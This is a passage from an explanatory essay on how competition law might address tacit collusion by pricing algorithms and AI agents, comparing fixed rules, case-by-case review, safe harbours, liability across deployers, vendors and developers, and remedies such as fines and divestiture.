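Settlements can be more detailed. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice proposed one with Agri Stats, which collects data from competing meat processors and sends them reports. Agri Stats would stop supplying price data and individual companies' production costs, and would have to offer most of its remaining information to buyers too. This would help buyers bargain, but wider publication can also help sellers coordinate, as the Danish concrete case illustrates. Like any settlement, this one would bind only the company that signed it.

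The British and German powers fit tacit collusion best, because they let regulators act on markets that work badly without having to find an offence. In 2014 Britain's Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, found that the three largest cement producers were coordinating tacitly. The remedies included the sale of a cement plant, limits on publishing production data and a ban on general letters announcing price rises. Germany's Section 32f, in force since 2023, lists uniform or coordinated conduct among the possible causes of a disruption of competition. The Bundeskartellamt opened its first proceeding under it in 2025, on wholesale fuel and the published price assessments that traders use in their contracts.

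The European Commission has no equivalent power. Beneke and Mackenrodt point out in *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion* that the Commission could not ban a type of pricing algorithm across a market even if its own inquiry found the algorithm harmful. It consulted on such a power in 2020 but never obtained one.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case review

Whoever has the power to set a permitted region must decide how much to settle in advance. Hartline and colleagues classify proposals by legal standard. A per se rule prohibits any program that fails a stated test, while under the rule of reason investigators look at the firm's market first. Most ways of checking a program can work under either standard.

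| What the authority examines | As a fixed rule | As case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The firm supplies a formal proof that its program meets published requirements | An expert judges from the code how competitive the program is in its market |
| Responses to test inputs | Every program takes the same tests and needs the same result | Inspectors design inputs for the firm's market |
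| Trading data | The firm must pass a regret audit | Investigators first work out which costs are credible for the firm |

Hartline and colleagues also count compulsory pricing wrappers and outright bans on algorithms as fixed rules. Their example of an outright ban is San Francisco's ordinance, although it covers only software that analyses nonpublic competitor data.

A firm can check its compliance with a fixed rule before it starts trading. But a rule that ignores the circumstances will prohibit some competitive programs, and a firm that knows the tests in advance can train its program to pass them. A regulator that reviews each case can consider a sudden rise in costs or an unusual market, but the firm learns only afterwards whether its pricing was lawful.

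Review can also fail for lack of proof, as two cases in the OECD note show. Norway's competition authority fined three grocery groups 4.9 billion kroner over an arrangement that let their "price hunters" collect one another's shelf prices several times a day. The groups objected that anyone could see those prices. The authority replied that a chain had little reason to cut a price if its rivals would match it within hours, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision.

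Spain's authority was less successful against cigarette makers that received their rivals' daily sales figures from a shared wholesaler. A court overturned its 2019 decision in 2025, partly because the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data. Some of the alleged effects had continued after companies lost access to the figures. Both authorities could at least point to an exchange of information, whereas a case against self-learning programs would have to rely entirely on their effect on prices.

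Beneke and Mackenrodt propose a standard between these two. The authority would first have to use prices and costs to show a pattern that innocent parallel pricing cannot explain. The firm would then have to prove that its algorithm does not use collusive strategies. This would encourage firms to use software they can explain, but it would also put a heavy burden on a shop that rents its agent and has never seen the code.

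### What a safe harbour would protect

With a safe harbour, the authority promises not to challenge certain conduct later, which goes further than leaving that conduct off a list of prohibitions. A seller could install an approved agent, or keep its prices under a published limit, without paying economists to predict how a court would view its conduct. The authority could then concentrate on sellers outside the safe harbour.

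The danger is that the permitted region may include high prices. In the two-seller example, a limit 25 per cent above the benchmark would include the joint-profit prices, and the authority would have promised not to act against them.

Authorities have already withdrawn some safe harbours for exchanging information. American guidance from 1996 treated health care data at least three months old as unlikely to raise concern, but the Department of Justice dropped that rule in 2023. EU guidelines from 2010 presumed that data on individual firms was harmless after a year. The 2023 guidelines replaced that fixed period with questions about the particular market, such as how long contracts usually last. Research has also weakened the assumption that aggregated data is safe. The OECD cites work by Awaya and Krishna showing that firms can sustain almost perfect collusion using total sales figures,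 if the totals reveal enough about each rival.

An authority could limit the damage by making the protection temporary and excluding firms that had agreed on prices. It could also keep the right to withdraw protection from future conduct if prices rose. But it should not fine firms for relying on the protection while it lasted, or the safe harbour would give them no certainty.

### Should the law wait for evidence of harm?

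Harrington and Kaplow would both extend liability beyond agreements. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) moves cautiously in the same direction. Because autonomous systems can cause harm that nobody intended, the OECD suggests asking whether the firm could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Authorities might examine how the firm designed and supervised its system instead of looking only for intent. The OECD also mentions the milder option of giving authorities the right to audit systems and obtain documentation, without creating new prohibitions.

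France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, would rather start with existing law. Its opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), drew on about 40 responses to a public consultation. Respondents thought collusion might arise if agents set prices for sellers and negotiated them for buyers, especially if most businesses used one of a few agents. The authority considers this uncertain and thinks agents' role is too limited for collusion at present, because they cannot yet negotiate or truly act for a buyer in a purchase.

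It therefore recommends fully enforcing existing law. If a particular innovation needs more, it recommends starting with soft law, such as guidelines, or with consultations modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission can specify what a large platform must do to comply. It also recommends that any new legislation come from the EU. Most respondents also wanted a stable legal framework, partly because legislation moves so slowly compared with the technology.

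The opinion is more persuasive about shopping agents than about pricing in general. Sellers already use software to set prices, and this seems to have raised margins at some German petrol stations. The authority cites recent emergency orders against Meta as evidence that competition law can be applied quickly. Those orders concerned rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, so they do not show that existing law can be used against tacit collusion. Agents may also soon play a larger role. The opinion describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents represented both buyers and sellers, and a Mastercard system, launched in June 2026, for payments between agents.

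Companies have their own reasons for caution. Business at OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), written for the OECD's competition committee, describes information exchanges as common and often necessary in business. The legal scholar Salil Mehra, whose work Beneke and Mackenrodt discuss, thinks neither a per se rule nor the rule of reason suits pricing algorithms. He prefers dialogue with industry and targeted regulation.

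Others hope that buyers' own agents will keep prices down by comparing more offers. Beneke and Mackenrodt doubt this would be enough, because customers who respond faster do not necessarily make undercutting more profitable if rivals match the price cut at once. The Autorité de la concurrence also warns that an agent that automatically reorders the same product may stop looking for cheaper ones.

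Posner objected to Kaplow on different grounds, arguing that competition authorities should not become price regulators at all. Competition law also tolerates high profits when a firm has won a monopoly fairly, so it might seem odd to punish several successful firms for the same prices. Beneke and Mackenrodt reply that tacit collusion can weaken the incentive to innovate. A firm that cuts its costs has more reason to undercut its rivals, which could end the high prices, so it may prefer not to invest in lowering its costs.

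The two roles are less separate than the objection suggests. After a market investigation into energy, the CMA itself capped charges for households with prepayment meters from 2017. But that cap covered a single product with well-documented costs, and the companies supplying it already had a regulator.

### Who pays for mistakes?

The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case review depends largely on how much harm mistakes do. In the earlier example, a fixed list prohibits 40 collusive programs and 95 competitive ones. A case-by-case review might catch only 20 collusive programs and wrongly condemn two competitive ones. To compare the harm, we can assume that each program runs a separate market like the two-seller example and that all the markets are the same size.

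| | Fixed list | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive markets corrected | 40 | 20 |
| Competitive markets disrupted | 95 | 2 |
| Saving to buyers, at 0.070 per buyer in each corrected market | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Loss per buyer in each disrupted market that would cancel the saving | 0.029 | 0.70 |

Buyers gain only 0.191 each in a competitive market, so the review would help buyers overall even if both of its mistakes destroyed the market. The fixed list is better for buyers only if a mistake reduces each buyer's gain by less than about 0.015, or 8 per cent of their gain in a competitive market. This comparison leaves out the cost of the investigations and the losses to firms.

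A mistaken ban on pricing software can hurt both buyers and the firm using it. Beneke and Mackenrodt note that good software can help a firm find customers who would switch for a discount and serve people who would not pay the usual price. A firm forced to drop the software may return to a single higher price. It also loses what it spent on the program and must pay for a replacement.

Small sellers that rent their agents are especially exposed. They often cannot inspect the agent's code or change how it works. Compliance also costs them a larger share of their revenue. A certificate costing $5,000 a year would take 5 per cent of the revenue of a shop with annual sales of $100,000, but 0.005 per cent for a retailer with sales of $100 million. According to the French opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. If an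 update to one company's model made agents fail a fixed test, many small sellers could therefore be in breach on the same day.

Exempting small sellers would be simple but risky, because a thousand small shops with the same vendor may together make up most of a market. An authority could instead require the vendor to pass the tests in place of the shops, and base the tests' strictness on the combined market share of the vendor's customers.

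### When the vendor, deployer and developer differ

An AI agent that sets a shop's prices may involve three companies. The shop, called the deployer, rents the agent from a vendor, which may have built it on a language model from a separate developer.

| Company | What it usually controls | What it can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Whether to use the agent, upper and lower price limits, some instructions | Its own costs and sales, and rivals' public prices |
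| Vendor | Default instructions, data sources, the goal the agent pursues | Prices across all its customers |
| Developer | Training and updates of the model | Little about the markets where the model sets prices |

Beneke and Mackenrodt would hold both suppliers and users of pricing software liable. Suppliers would have a reason to design software that avoids collusion, and users would have a reason to demand it and watch the results. They compare this with *AC-Treuhand*, a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held a consultancy liable for helping to run cartels in markets where it sold nothing. But the consultancy had helped companies that were breaking the law. If tacit collusion remains legal, a supplier has no offence to assist, so liability would first require the kind of new prohibition that Beneke and Mackenrodt are considering.

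The standard of fault is also disputed. Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two competition lawyers, have suggested strict liability, which would make firms liable for the harm even if they were not careless. This would avoid long arguments about who could have predicted what a learning program would do. Beneke and Mackenrodt worry that strict liability would discourage useful software. They also doubt that firms are as helpless as they may claim, since some suppliers advertise that their products avoid price wars.

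The OECD reports that authorities in its member countries think the users and designers of a tool may both be liable if they foresee that it will coordinate prices. The authorities also caution against extending liability to cases where a tool only helps one firm analyse its own position.

A test of foresight and control would assign responsibility according to what went wrong. A deployer that told its agent never to start a price war should answer for that instruction. If the vendor wrote the instruction into every customer's agent, the vendor is the better party to hold responsible, because only the vendor could see prices rising across its customers. A developer that releases a general-purpose model would seldom know enough to be at fault, unless it sold the model for pricing or ignored clear warnings. It could still have to announce updates and keep old versions available, so that vendors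 could test new versions before their customers' prices changed.

Vendors may try to add contract clauses that pass fines on to their customers. A large retailer can refuse such a clause, but a small shop probably can't, so lawmakers would have to limit these clauses if they want vendors to bear the cost of their own designs.

### Which remedies would work?

Beneke and Mackenrodt argue that outlawing tacit collusion is pointless without remedies that stop it. They favour fines partly because fines do not require the authority to say how to write the software. A program that learns from rewards could count the expected fine as a cost.

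The right fine is hard to set. In the two-seller example, the sellers together gain 0.018 per buyer from the joint-profit prices. If the authority catches one case in ten, the fine must exceed 0.18 per buyer to make collusion unprofitable. The same fine imposed by mistake on two competing sellers would take about two thirds of their profit. Beneke and Mackenrodt think authorities could reduce such mistakes by using neural networks to estimate the competitive price. Authorities would still need reliable cost data.

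An authority could instead order changes to the program, for example to stop it from raising a price based on a prediction that rivals will follow. This option partly answers Breyer's argument, but inspectors would still have to test whether the program complies with the order.

Regulators could order a firm to sell part of its business instead of regulating its software. Beneke and Mackenrodt would use such sales to make competitors less alike, because firms with different costs find it harder to settle on a common price. An airline, for example, might have to sell airport slots to a carrier that does not yet fly the route. The prospect of losing future profits this way would also discourage firms from colluding in the first place. But a firm with a single plant has no separate part to sell, and splitting a large business can raise its costs. Unequal costs also don't guarantee competitive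 prices. In Hartline and colleagues' simulation, prices usually settled near the level that maximises the sellers' joint profit, even though one seller's unit cost was twice the other's.

Merger control lets authorities act before harm occurs, and it already covers tacit collusion. Beneke and Mackenrodt recommend that authorities reviewing a merger consider the pricing algorithms used in that market. An authority could apply the same reasoning when two vendors of pricing agents merge, even if none of their customers do, because one company's software might then set most of a market's prices.
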